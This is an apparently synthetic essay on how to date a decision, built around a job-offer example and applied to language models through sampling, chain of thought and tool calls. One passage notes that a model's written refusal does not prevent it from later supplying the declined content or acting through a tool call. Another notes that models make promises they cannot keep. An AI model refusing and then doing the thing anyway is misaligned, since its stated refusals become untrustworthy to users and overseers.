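# When a decision counts as made: criteria for the timing of commitment in people and AI systems

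## What it means to ask when a decision was made

A decision is the event in which an agent goes from being unsettled about what to do to being settled. Philosophers of action study it because it comes between thinking about what to do and doing it. Neuroscientists have tried to time it in the laboratory, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Timing a decision requires a criterion, which is some change that marks when the agent has decided. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several criteria, and these often place the same decision at different times. The disagreement now extends to AI systems, which announce choices, write out long stretches of reasoning and act through software.

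### One job offer, six dates

A woman has two job offers. On Monday she tells a friend she is taking the first, though she is still weighing it against the second. On Tuesday night she settles on the first. On Wednesday she stops comparing the offers, and on Friday she signs the contract.

| Criterion | She has decided once... | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | she forms the intention to take the job | Tuesday night |
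| Closure | she stops reconsidering and plans on the basis of the choice | Wednesday |
| Evidence | further evidence or reasoning no longer changes the choice | No date until one knows what would have changed her mind |
| Awareness | she becomes conscious of having decided | Tuesday night, if she noticed at the time |
| Stopping | she can no longer stop the action | Friday, as she signs |
| Declaration | she declares the choice in a way that binds her | Friday, by signing |

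Most of these dates depend on details that the story leaves out. Tuesday is right for the intention criterion only if "settles on it" means that she formed an intention then. The philosopher Alfred Mele, in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), treats deciding this way, as a momentary mental act of forming an intention. *Conative Phenomenology*, a post on a philosophy blog, takes the stricter view that a person with any hesitation left has not yet truly decided. On that view, Tuesday is still right if she was idly checking a choice she had no doubts about when she compared offers on Wednesday morning, but not if she was wavering.

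Under the closure criterion, she decided on Wednesday if she stopped comparing the options that day, began to rely on her choice, say by giving notice on her flat, and did not go back to the question. Stopping alone is not enough, since she might have stopped because she was tired and started again on Thursday.

The story doesn't establish when she decided under the evidence criterion. If a higher salary offer from the rival firm on Thursday would have won her over, she was still undecided then, whatever had happened on Tuesday night. If she wanted the first job so badly that nothing she could have learned from Sunday onwards would have changed her mind, she had decided before she spoke to her friend, and Monday's weighing made no difference to the result. Both possibilities fit every event in the story, because they concern what she would have done had things gone differently.

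People usually become aware of a decision as they settle it, but she might have woken on Wednesday and realised that she had settled the matter the night before. To apply the stopping criterion, we have to choose which action counts. If the action is signing, her last chance to stop comes while the pen is moving. If it is starting work a month later, she can still pull out after Friday, though perhaps with consequences. The declaration criterion depends on whom she tells. Her remark on Monday put her under no obligation to the firm. If she had written "I accept" to the firm that day, and that had been enough to bind her, the criterion would have dated her decision to Monday, when she was still undecided. The declaration and stopping criteria agree here only because the chosen action, signing, is itself a declaration.

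A declaration, meaning an explicit statement of a choice, can precede a decision, make it or report it afterwards. On Monday the declaration came first. On Friday the signature made the decision, at least for anyone who holds the declaration criterion. If she had phoned her mother on Thursday with the news, the declaration would have reported a decision she had already made. She could have used the same words each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that people ordinarily express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which has the form of a plain belief about the future. It also notes that English speakers will say that someone "is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before he has taken any step towards going. Similarly, "I'm taking the job" can be a forecast, a report or, when said to the right person, an acceptance.

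The decision is also distinct from the operative choice, which is the choice that governs what the agent goes on to do. The two usually match, and the choice she settled on in the night from Tuesday to Wednesday is the one she acts on when she signs on Friday. But if a phone call on Thursday evening had turned her towards the rival job, neither Monday's declaration nor that night's decision would have determined what she signed, though both would still have happened. An operative choice also need not begin with a decision. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes making a decision as a way of forming an intention, which leaves room for other ways, such as drifting into a plan without ever settling the question. The act itself may never follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who intends to write a book review and has not yet opened the book.

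### Why the date matters

Suppose she learns on Thursday that the new office is ten minutes from her sister's house, and afterwards tells people that she took the job to be near her sister. Whether this can be true depends on when she decided. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that when a person has several reasons that would each make sense of an action, the one that explains it is the one that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that the barber sells it, but that is not why he went. On Davidson's view, a reason can explain a decision only if the person had it before deciding. The woman's explanation may therefore be accurate if she decided on Friday. If she decided on Tuesday, her sister's address cannot have been her reason for deciding,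 though it may have helped to keep her to the decision until Friday.

The date of her decision also affects how far the friend can rely on her word. Suppose she tells the friend on Monday that she is taking the job, and the friend starts looking for someone to rent her room. If she then turns the job down, the friend's effort is wasted, for one of two reasons. She may have decided by Monday and changed her mind later, in which case what she said was true when she said it. Or she may not have decided when she spoke, in which case she misreported her own state of mind, and the friend has reason to doubt her next announcement as soon as she makes it.

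People are not especially good at making this allowance. *Words or Deeds?* (2026), a paper on how language models predict what their users will do, reviews the evidence on human promises. In online conversations about charity, some participants agreed to donate and then gave less than they had said, or nothing. The wording of a promise helps somewhat in predicting whether it will be kept. In a high-stakes game show, players who hedged or merely implied that they would cooperate ended up cooperating less often than players who said it outright. Yet in a study by Chen and Houser, observers who could tell a promise from empty talk still overestimated how often people keep promises, and could not reliably identify which promises people would break.

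The date also matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. A brother who thinks the job is a mistake can try to persuade her until argument can no longer change her mind, and the evidence criterion identifies when that is. If that point comes on Wednesday and she signs the contract on Friday, he may still be able to stop her during those two days by hiding the contract. Someone who asks only whether she has decided, and hears "yes", does not learn whether persuasion or obstruction is still possible.

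### How a language model produces text

All of this also applies to language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a language model as a system that takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The surrounding program then draws one of these at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this until the reply is finished.

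If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no", the answer isn't fixed until the program randomly picks one, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. The chosen word then becomes part of the text the model uses to produce everything that follows, including any reasons it gives.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model first computes a raw score s(w) for each token w. The program divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, by a formula that appears in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides:

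P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T), with the sum running over all tokens v.

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. For the four words above, T = 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02, while T = 2 brings them closer together, at about 0.35 and 0.15. At temperature 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the program always takes the most probable token. This removes the randomness of the draw, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 will output "yes" on every run. An answer that never varies at temperature 0 is therefore no proof of a strong preference.

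Between reading the text and returning the probabilities, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with each piece of text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record its activations and look for signs of what it will write later.

Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Each token of it becomes part of the text the model works from, so the reasoning can affect what follows. But the model produces this reasoning the same way it produces all other text, and it may not accurately describe how the model reached the answer. The place where the answer appears also doesn't show when the model settled on it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a reader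 cannot tell from the final answer when the model's preference for it became stable. The woman's weighing on Monday raised the same doubt.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer adds software that watches for output in a set format, known as a tool call, and carries it out, for instance by running a search or sending a message. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a much simpler setting, where the model names one of four directions and its position in a small maze changes accordingly. For a model with tools, the tool call is the nearest thing to signing the contract. It differs from a signature in that the software can hold the call back and check it after the model has finished writing it, so the last chance to stop the action may lie outside the model.

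A model's tools also limit which promises it can keep. A model can write "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it cannot send the reminder if its developer has given it no way to start up again tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes this failing from the more familiar one in which an agent could have kept its promise and did not. In the model's case, the promise is already impossible to keep when the model makes it.

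A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is also output, generated token by token like any other text. Writing it does not prevent the model from supplying what it declined to give later in the same reply, or from issuing a tool call that does so. In the terms used for the job offer, a refusal is a declaration, and finding the operative choice requires looking at what follows.

### Whether a model can intend anything

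Some philosophers will object that a language model cannot decide anything because it has no intentions. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) discusses intentionality, which in philosophy means the way a thought is about something and is broader than intending to act. It distinguishes the intentionality of a person's own mental states from "derived" intentionality, which users and interpreters attribute to a system that has none of its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models actually have intentionality or the forms of agency that people sometimes see in them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and argues that they cannot have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. Mandelkern and Linzen, among its opponents, suggest that the required intention may be very slight, roughly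 that of belonging to a community of speakers. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models cannot.

The question is open. Much of this dispute is also about what it takes to mean something by one's words, which is quite different from what it takes to be settled on a course of action.

Researchers can apply most of the six criteria without first settling whether models have intentions. Zhang and colleagues define commitment purely in terms of the model's probabilities. The model commits at the earliest point where it favours its eventual answer by a set margin and does not switch again before that answer appears, provided this happens before the answer is readable in the text. They say they are not claiming to measure belief in any unrestricted sense. For actions, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly force the model to choose partway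 through its reasoning and find the point after which its choice stays the same. Someone who is certain that models intend nothing can accept both measurements, and can also check whether software could still have blocked a tool call, or whether a model that wrote "I won't" then did it anyway.

One can partly test closure by checking whether a model's later text returns to the alternatives and whether its later steps assume the choice. For intention, one can test at most whether something in the model has the function that intentions have in people. Awareness is the hardest of the six criteria to test. Even with human subjects, experimenters learn about it by asking, and Mele, in the volume edited by Feltz and colleagues, calls what they measure "report-level" consciousness. A model can produce such a report, but the philosophers disagree about whether there is any awareness behind it.

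## Deciding as the act of forming an intention

*Deciding* (Mele 2003) defends the view behind the intention criterion, that deciding is a momentary mental action of forming an intention. On this view, a decision has a time but no duration, and it is something the agent does, unlike falling asleep. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) quotes a later passage in which Mele writes that the intention arises in the act of deciding, "not after it". If the woman with two job offers decided at 11:40 on Tuesday night to take the first job, then at 11:39 she did not yet intend to take it, and from 11:40 she did.

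### What the definition leaves out

On Mele's view, a student who claims to have been up all night deciding to major in English was up all night deliberating or fretting, and made the decision at the end. Visible signs of hard thinking, such as lists and long phone calls, are part of the deliberation, which may end without a decision.

A person can want one option most, and expect to take it, without having decided on it. In Mele's example, someone has recently insulted Ed. Ed wants to retaliate more than he wants to hold back, and he infers from his past behavior in similar situations that he probably will. But he has moral qualms and is still thinking about whether to do it. He could honestly tell a friend "I'll probably get him back", and might well be right, while still being undecided. The example poses a difficulty for philosophers who try to explain intentions in terms of desires and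 beliefs alone, since Ed has a strong desire and a matching belief but has not yet settled on anything.

People also acquire many intentions without deciding. When Mele unlocks his office door in the morning, he intends to unlock it but hasn't decided to, because he does it every day and nothing has made him wonder whether he should. If he heard a fight inside, he might stop, consider walking away, and then decide to unlock the door. The unlocking would look much the same in both cases, but only the second would include a decision whose timing could be determined.

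Intentions also differ in how soon the action is due. Philosophers use "proximal" for an intention to act right away, such as to phone one's mother now, and "distal" for an intention to act later, such as one formed on Tuesday to attend a meeting on Friday. The best-known laboratory experiments on when people feel they make a decision concern proximal intentions, but most decisions people agonise over produce distal ones.

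### Certainty that does not come from evidence

Ed bases his forecast on evidence about himself, and someone who knew him well could make the same forecast from the same evidence. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire and the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958) that a person can instead be certain of what she will do because she has decided to do it, without having gathered evidence that she will.

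If the woman had tried on Monday to predict which job she would take, she would have had to use facts that her friend could also have used, such as her habit of picking the safer option. By Wednesday she has learned nothing new about her habits, but she is sure that she will take the first job because she has made up her mind. She treated the pay and her other reasons as reasons to take the job, not as evidence that she would take it.

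According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best-known objection comes from Paul Grice. He wrote that if deciding gives people beliefs about the future for which they had no evidence, it is "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He proposed instead that the woman infers what she will do from knowing the condition of her own will and knowing that taking a job is within her power. Her certainty still depends on the decision, but the decision serves as evidence. David Velleman, who thinks that intentions are a kind of belief, replies that the evidence need not come first. If she knows that her intentions usually take effect, forming one gives her the evidence she needs. Critics answer that this makes intention too much like faith. By the same reasoning, a man with no evidence that he can leap a chasm could believe that he can, provided he knew that believing it would get him across.

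This dispute matters less for working out when someone decided than it might seem, because people can decide without becoming certain. A man who knows he is forgetful may intend to post some bills on his way to work without believing that he will. Some philosophers would say that he intends only to try. Others hold that forming an intention makes a person more confident than he would otherwise have been, though perhaps still not very confident. Either way, a confident "I will" is a poor guide to whether the speaker has decided, since Ed could say it fairly confidently before deciding and the forgetful man could not say it confidently afterwards.

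### Choosing without a verdict on what is best

In his later work, Donald Davidson identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. On his view, reaching the judgement and forming the intention are the same event, so we could date a decision by finding the point in someone's reasoning where she concludes that one option is better.

Michael Bratman, whose own theory treats intentions as elements of plans, objected that people can choose when they know that neither option is best. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay and has no reason to prefer either. Eugene Chislenko replied that the ass need not choose between equals, because it can drift until it finds itself slightly closer to one bale and then pick that one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, drifting does not help with options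 that are too different to count as equally good. Suppose the woman were choosing between a museum post and a place on a research ship, and thought neither was better. A small rise in the museum's salary would not settle the matter, yet she could still choose.

On a weaker version of Davidson's view, an intention is only the judgement that an action is no worse than the alternatives. The woman could then judge this of both jobs and would count as intending to take both, even though she knows she can take only one. People can also decide against their own verdict, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit and then decides to carry on. Davidson answered that the smoker judges against smoking in light of the considerations he has reviewed, but judges without qualification that smoking is better. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers have accepted this answer, since it seems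 possible to act against an unqualified judgement too.

Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), treats choice as a distinct act that need not follow a judgement about what is best. A person can choose first and only later come to think that she chose the better option. If the woman tells her friend on Thursday that the first job was clearly better, she may be reporting a view that she formed after choosing. If she had written "the first job is better" in her diary on Monday, the entry would show that she had made that judgement by then, but not that she had decided.

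### How anyone controls a momentary act

If deciding is an action, the agent has to control it, and it is hard to see how. Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, describes what control involves in ordinary cases. Someone tracing a picture aims to follow the line, and she brings the pen back when it strays. Some purely mental actions are controlled in the same way. For example, a person silently reciting a text can notice a wrong word and correct it. In both cases, an idea of what she is trying to do guides what happens and lets her tell whether she has succeeded.

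Deciding does not fit this pattern well. Shepherd illustrates the problem with the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot with six seconds remaining in a 1987 NBA Finals game. He was rather far from the basket and decided not to shoot. Four seconds later, he took a hook shot from much closer. When he shot, he had a definite idea of what he was trying to do. His decision not to shoot could not have been guided in the same way, because if he had already intended to decide against shooting, there would have been little left to decide. At most he intended to decide what to do, and that intention is equally compatible with shooting and with waiting. Shepherd borrows an image from the philosopher Jenann Ismael, who compares making a decision to trying to follow a path made by one's own footprints.

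An agent can't simply look up what she wants most and go along with it, because deliberating can change what she wants. When the woman pictures the commute to the first job, she may like the job less than she did a minute ago, and she still has to settle when to stop picturing things. A general desire to do what is best doesn't help either, since it leaves open which option is best.

Some philosophers conclude that deciding is not an action. Galen Strawson thinks that what people experience as the act of deciding is, at least in most cases, a rational reflex. Wayne Wu is open to a similar view, on which people control their deliberation and the decision is its automatic result. If this were right, a decision would still happen at the moment the intention arises, but the agent would not be doing anything at that moment, contrary to Mele's definition.

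Shepherd's answer starts from skilled movement. He borrows the example of Sue, who swivels her hips while dancing to the Grateful Dead. She did not plan the swivel, but she does it intentionally. Her intention to dance, her stock of practised movements and her attention to the music together produce it. According to Shepherd, the intention to decide what to do plays the same role in deliberation as Sue's intention to dance. Mental operations such as imagining, comparing and forming an intention correspond to her practised movements. The woman forms an intention when she is attending to a plan, or to a reason for it, and recognises that settling on it is now appropriate, perhaps because the plan is good enough or because time is running out. Her decision gets its content from that plan, which is how an intention that was open between two jobs can lead to a decision in favour of one of them.

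Shepherd cites neurofeedback experiments as evidence that people control mental operations much as they control their bodies. Participants see or hear a live signal of their own brain activity and learn to change that activity voluntarily. The experiments make the comparison with bodily skill more plausible, but they support the final step of his argument only indirectly, because the participants were not making decisions. A sceptic can also ask whether the woman controls her recognition that it is time to settle any more than she controls the intention that follows, since noticing things often just happens to people. Shepherd replies that sceptics already accept much of deliberation as action. Strawson, for example, allows that people can deliberately bring their attention back to a problem. Someone who accepts this needs a special reason to treat the last step of deliberation differently,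 and Shepherd doubts that there is one.

On his account, an intention that arises without any deliberation is not the product of an action, however deliberate it looks from outside. He accepts this drawback but limits it by allowing that deliberation can be very short. A person who sees two equally good options may be uncertain for an instant, recognise that it doesn't matter which she takes, and decide.

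### Whether an intention must come before the decision

Mele and Shepherd both rely on an intention that exists before the decision, the intention to decide what to do. For Mele, it is part of what makes deciding intentional. Some intentions arise without a decision, as the office door example shows, and the intention to decide what to do can be one of them. This avoids a regress in which every decision needs an earlier intention, every intention comes from a decision, and nobody can ever make a first decision.

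Hugh McCann denied that a decision needs any earlier attitude to make it intentional. On his view, deciding is intentional in itself. When a person decides, she intends to decide, and to decide exactly as she does. Shepherd objects that this makes control harder to understand. If no earlier state helps explain why a person forms one intention rather than another, it is unclear what her control over the intention could consist in.

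Small children pose a problem for Mele's version. A two-year-old can decide between an apple and a banana, but she probably has no concept of a decision yet, and without one she can hardly intend to make a decision. She can still intend to eat one of them, and that intention may be enough to prompt a decision. Mele's version could then keep the claim that an earlier intention helps to produce each decision, without requiring that intention to be about deciding.

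On any of these views, the agent is normally unsettled about what to do just before she decides, so one can date a decision by finding when that unsettled period ended. Being unsettled involves more than lacking an intention. On an ordinary morning, Mele has no intention to unlock his door until he reaches it, but he is not unsettled about whether to unlock it.

### Intending as an action already under way

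Some philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* reject the assumption behind all of this, that an intention is a mental state that begins at some moment and later causes an action. Michael Thompson holds that to intend to do something is already to be making progress towards doing it, though perhaps so little that it would sound odd to mention it. Someone can be crossing the road even if they never reach the other side. Similarly, on Thompson's view, the woman can be on her way to taking the job before she has written to the firm.

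If this is correct, there is no separate inner act whose timing the intention criterion could identify. Deciding to take the job is at most the earliest part of taking it. Asking when that part began would be like asking when someone began to bake a cake if she bought flour and eggs last week and turned on the oven today. There may be no fact about which of these was the start.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main arguments for the view. The first is that the view explains why people intend to do things, as opposed to merely intending that something be the case, since an action is the kind of thing one can be in the middle of. The second is that it explains why explaining behaviour by an action in progress is so closely tied to explaining it by an intention. If a man is cracking eggs because he is making an omelette, it seems to follow that he is cracking them because he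 intends to make one.

But those who hold that intentions are mental states can accommodate both points, and several ordinary intentions fit Thompson's view badly. A person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn still has the intention, but it is strange to describe him as progressing towards something he can no longer do. Someone may intend to have wine with dinner or dessert after it, but not both, and it is hard to name the action she is now in the middle of. These cases favour treating intention as a state. The baking example is still a reason for caution about saying when a decision was made, because people often drift into an undertaking with no clear point at which they took it on.

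### The toxin puzzle

If forming an intention is something a person does, it seems she should be able to do it for money. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will establish whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind and not drink.

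This is harder to plan than it looks. Your first idea is that tonight you will form the intention to drink, then collect the money and not drink. But if that is your plan at midnight, you do not intend to drink. Next you resolve to go through with it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. Then you notice that drinking would gain you nothing, because by the afternoon the money will already be in your account or not.

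The billionaire's contract forbids you from giving yourself another reason to drink, such as by signing an agreement to donate everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, all you can do is keep repeating "I will drink that toxin" to yourself.

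The muttering does not work because the billionaire is paying for a state of being settled on drinking the toxin. Someone who expects to have no reason to drink tomorrow, and a good reason not to, is not in that state, whatever she says at midnight. Badly wanting to intend to drink does not produce the intention either, because that desire is about her own state of mind at midnight, and the intention has to be about what she will do in the afternoon. At most, Kavka writes, she intends to intend to drink the toxin.

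*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide though not universal agreement that ordinary rational people could not form the intention simply by making a decision. People disagree mainly about what stops them. Kavka explains it by saying that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and only a reason to drink can support the intention. He compares this with belief. Nobody can believe something just because someone offers them money to, since beliefs depend on evidence, much as intentions depend on reasons for action.

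This challenges the view that deciding is an action. Kavka remarks that if intentions were simply decisions, and decisions were fully under the agent's control, there would be no puzzle. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, argues instead that most people cannot form the intention because they are convinced that they will not drink, and a person cannot intend to do something she is convinced she won't even try to do. In normal cases, the lack of a reason to drink matters because it produces this conviction. On this account, deciding can still be an action, but a person can perform it only if her beliefs allow it.

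To show that the belief is the real obstacle, Mele imagines Ted, who has no reason to drink the toxin but still expects to. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-lethal liquid toxin that comes near him, by trickery if necessary. Once the billionaire's vial arrives, Ted is convinced that he will drink it whatever he does. He can affect only whether he drinks it intentionally or by accident, and he does not care which, because the illness is the same. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, and he would have no reason to give this one up, since he would drink the toxin anyway. So he decides to stir it into a milkshake and drink it at 12:01 the next afternoon. He wins the million, although he knows he has no reason to drink the toxin.

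One could object that Ted's intention is his reason for drinking. Mele answers with an everyday example. If someone asks why he turned on his computer and he replies "because I intended to", he has ruled out an accident but has not given his reason, which was to show his daughter how the computer worked. Another critic may insist that nobody can do anything intentionally without a reason, so Ted cannot have formed the intention. Mele replies that this assumes the principle his example is meant to test. The reply is fair, but it also means that the example will not persuade someone who is sure of the principle. And since Mele needed an imaginary evil genius to construct a case in which someone wins the prize, Kavka's explanation remains a good guide to what ordinary people can intend.

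A person can also meet the belief condition without having decided. Ed thinks that he will probably retaliate, but he has not decided to. Expecting to drink would remove the obstacle to intending to drink, but the person would still have to settle the matter, as Ted does.

Other replies hold that you do have a good reason to drink. David Gauthier argues that forming the intention and then drinking leaves you a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than never having formed the intention. On his view, if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out, and someone who sees this at midnight can expect to drink and can sincerely intend to. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects both this argument and another that treats an intention as a promise to oneself. Kavka had already noticed that a promise to yourself would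 help only if you were one of the unusual people who never release themselves from such promises. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) also criticises Gauthier's reply, along with a related one by Edward McClennen.

The difficulty for Gauthier comes in the afternoon, when the money is already in the bank. He relies on comparing drinking with never having formed the intention, but by then you can only choose whether to drink and be ill or not drink and be well. Gauthier has to say that a rational person drinks anyway, because she is carrying out a plan that it was rational to adopt. If there are people like that, they can win the million, but only because at midnight they really are settled on drinking.

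## Being settled as no longer reconsidering

On Mele's view, the woman with two job offers decides in a single moment on Tuesday night. Michael Bratman, whose account underlies the closure criterion, starts from the days that follow. He thinks we can best understand an intention by looking at how it affects what a person thinks and does between the choice and the action. Other people can observe some of these effects, such as what she arranges and what she no longer discusses.

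### What an intention does before the action

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people settle things in advance instead of waiting until the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, and people often have too little of either when they have to act. The other is coordination. Until the woman settles where she will be working, she can't sensibly give notice on her flat, and her friend can't look for a new tenant.

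Bratman's example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan doesn't yet include a way of getting to the airport, so he has to find one. There is a limousine in the afternoon, but he has arranged to meet an old friend then, so he doesn't consider it. He compares the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting, for speed, convenience and cost. He never compares flying home with staying. His intention to fly home gives him a problem to solve, and his intention to meet his friend rules out one of the solutions.

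Desires don't constrain a person's thinking in this way. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. Intending to do both would be irrational. Likewise, on Wednesday the woman can still want the second job, but she can't plan on taking it if she is settled on the first.

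In Mele's example, Ed expected to retaliate but was not settled on it. Bratman offers a way to tell expecting from being settled. A runner who intends to run a marathon may know that it will wear down her sneakers. She will think about how to reach the track by nine, because she intends to be there by then, but she won't think about how to wear down the sneakers, and if the race did them no damage, she wouldn't look for another way to ruin them.

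Trying hard for a result doesn't prove that someone is settled on it. In Bratman's example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and gets a reward for hitting either target. He knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both. He still tries as hard as he can at each, because that improves his chances. Bratman argues that the player doesn't intend to hit the first target, because he would then have to intend to hit the second as well, and he knows that he can't hit both. Similarly, a woman who negotiates hard with two firms may not have chosen either, and what she has ruled out is better evidence of her choice than how hard she is working.

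### When new information should reopen the question

An intention that could never be changed would often do harm. Bratman counts resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention, but he describes it as a disposition not to reconsider "except in the face of some relevant change of belief or desire". He adds that this resistance should persist through some of those changes too.

Suppose a man has chosen a play over a piano concert. If he comes to believe that he can't see the play, he has to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend what he believes he can't do. If he hears another good thing about the play, he has no need to reconsider. The difficult cases lie in between. He may find at the theatre that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or learn on the way that a string quartet is performing the same evening. Davidson likened an intention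 to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to follow once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the effort of reconsidering. By the time the man reaches the theatre, he may have arranged dinner and a lift home around the play, and he would have to check each alternative against those arrangements.

He therefore separates the question of whether he would change his mind if he reconsidered from the question of whether the gain would justify the time and effort. If he would change his mind but the gain would be too small, he can reasonably see the play, even though he would reasonably have chosen the quartet had he stopped to think. He has then decided by the closure criterion, because he is acting on his plan and isn't reconsidering it. He may still be undecided by the evidence criterion, because the information in front of him would change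 his choice if he weighed it.

People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a decision. Mostly they rely on habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve a person over the long run. If a habit of ignoring small differences in price is a good one, then it is reasonable for a person to follow it and not reconsider, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have turned out well. But if habit rather than a further choice keeps her from reopening a question, she may never notice that it has closed, which makes it harder for her to tell when she made the decision.

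Not everyone agrees that explaining this requires a special state of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sergio Tenenbaum's argument that someone with a plan is under the same rational requirements as someone partway through a long action. If he is right, sticking to a plan for Friday is much like continuing to paint a half-finished fence.

### Resolutions made against expected temptation

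Bratman's basic definition allows a change of desire to reopen a question. That is inconvenient for someone who knows her desires will change at the wrong moment. Suppose the woman expects the rival firm to take her to lunch on Thursday, and knows she will come back wanting the second job. If she has only an ordinary intention to take the first job, she might give it up that afternoon.

Richard Holton's answer is that people can form resolutions. According to the encyclopedia, these are intentions to remain firm in one's intentions, and they are harder to reconsider than ordinary intentions. People form them when they expect their preferences or judgements to shift. If she resolves on Tuesday night to take the first job whatever she feels after lunch, she may prefer the second job on Thursday afternoon, and even judge it better, while remaining settled on the first. Anyone who relied on her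 honest answer that afternoon about which job she liked more would wrongly predict that she would sign for the second.

It is less clear why it would be rational to keep a resolution against one's present judgement. Bratman first proposed, roughly, that a person should not revise an intention if she would regret having done so by the time the plan was complete. She would probably regret switching if the lunch had only flattered her, but would not if she had learned over lunch that the first firm was about to close. He later appealed to the aim of governing one's own life over time as well as at each moment, which he thinks most people share. Some philosophers doubt that resolutions need separate treatment.

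Resisting temptation also complicates the notion of "no longer reconsidering". In *The Compass of Commitment*, Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael (2025) distinguish two ways of persisting, which they treat as the ends of a spectrum. One is "gritted-teeth" commitment, as when a bored and uncomfortable swimmer concentrates on her breathing and forces herself to finish the session. The other is "engaged" commitment, as when a musician is so absorbed in playing that nothing else tempts him. A person can also avoid temptation. In their example, Jacob avoids shops that sell junk food because he intends to eat better. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as self-control.

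The swimmer may think about getting out on every length, but on the more sensible reading she reconsiders only if she treats getting out as an open option and starts to weigh it against going on. If closure required her never to think about getting out, she would not have decided to finish until she had finished. The more sensible reading does make closure harder to measure, because if an experimenter asks what she is thinking about, she will mention getting out whether or not she is reconsidering.

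### How thinking changes after a choice

The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer gave closure a psychological counterpart in their model of action phases, which divides the pursuit of a goal into four parts. A person first weighs how desirable and feasible each of her wishes is. After choosing, she plans when, where and how to act, then acts, and finally evaluates the result. Psychologists often call this the Rubicon model, after the river Caesar crossed at the start of a civil war, because the choice at the end of the first phase is supposed to be like that crossing. Once she has made that choice, she no longer asks whether the goal is worth pursuing.

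The model predicts that if an experimenter interrupts people and asks for their thoughts, they will mention the merits of the options before the choice, such as the pay at each firm, and practical matters afterwards, such as when to call the movers. For the woman, the shift should come sometime between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Some people go further and make a specific plan for when and how they will act, which psychologists call an implementation intention. *Modeling Decision Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) cites research by Gollwitzer, Brandstätter and others in which such people deliberated less and persisted more, even when immediate incentives favoured something else. We would expect this on Bratman's account, but it doesn't show when the decision was made. A person can be settled on taking a job without having planned any of the details, and if making the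 plan is what reduces deliberation, the drop may come well after the choice. An undecided person can also draw up a detailed plan for each option to see which looks more manageable, and she would then be thinking about practical details, such as vans and train times, before she had decided.

### Three rules for giving up a goal

A programmer who wants a machine to act on intentions has to specify more exactly than a philosopher how strongly an intention resists reconsideration. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque specified the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. In the simplest version, an agent with a persistent goal keeps it until she believes that she has achieved it or that it is unachievable. They also allowed a weaker form of commitment, in which she may also drop the goal when she believes that some other specified condition holds, for instance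 that her reason for having it is gone.

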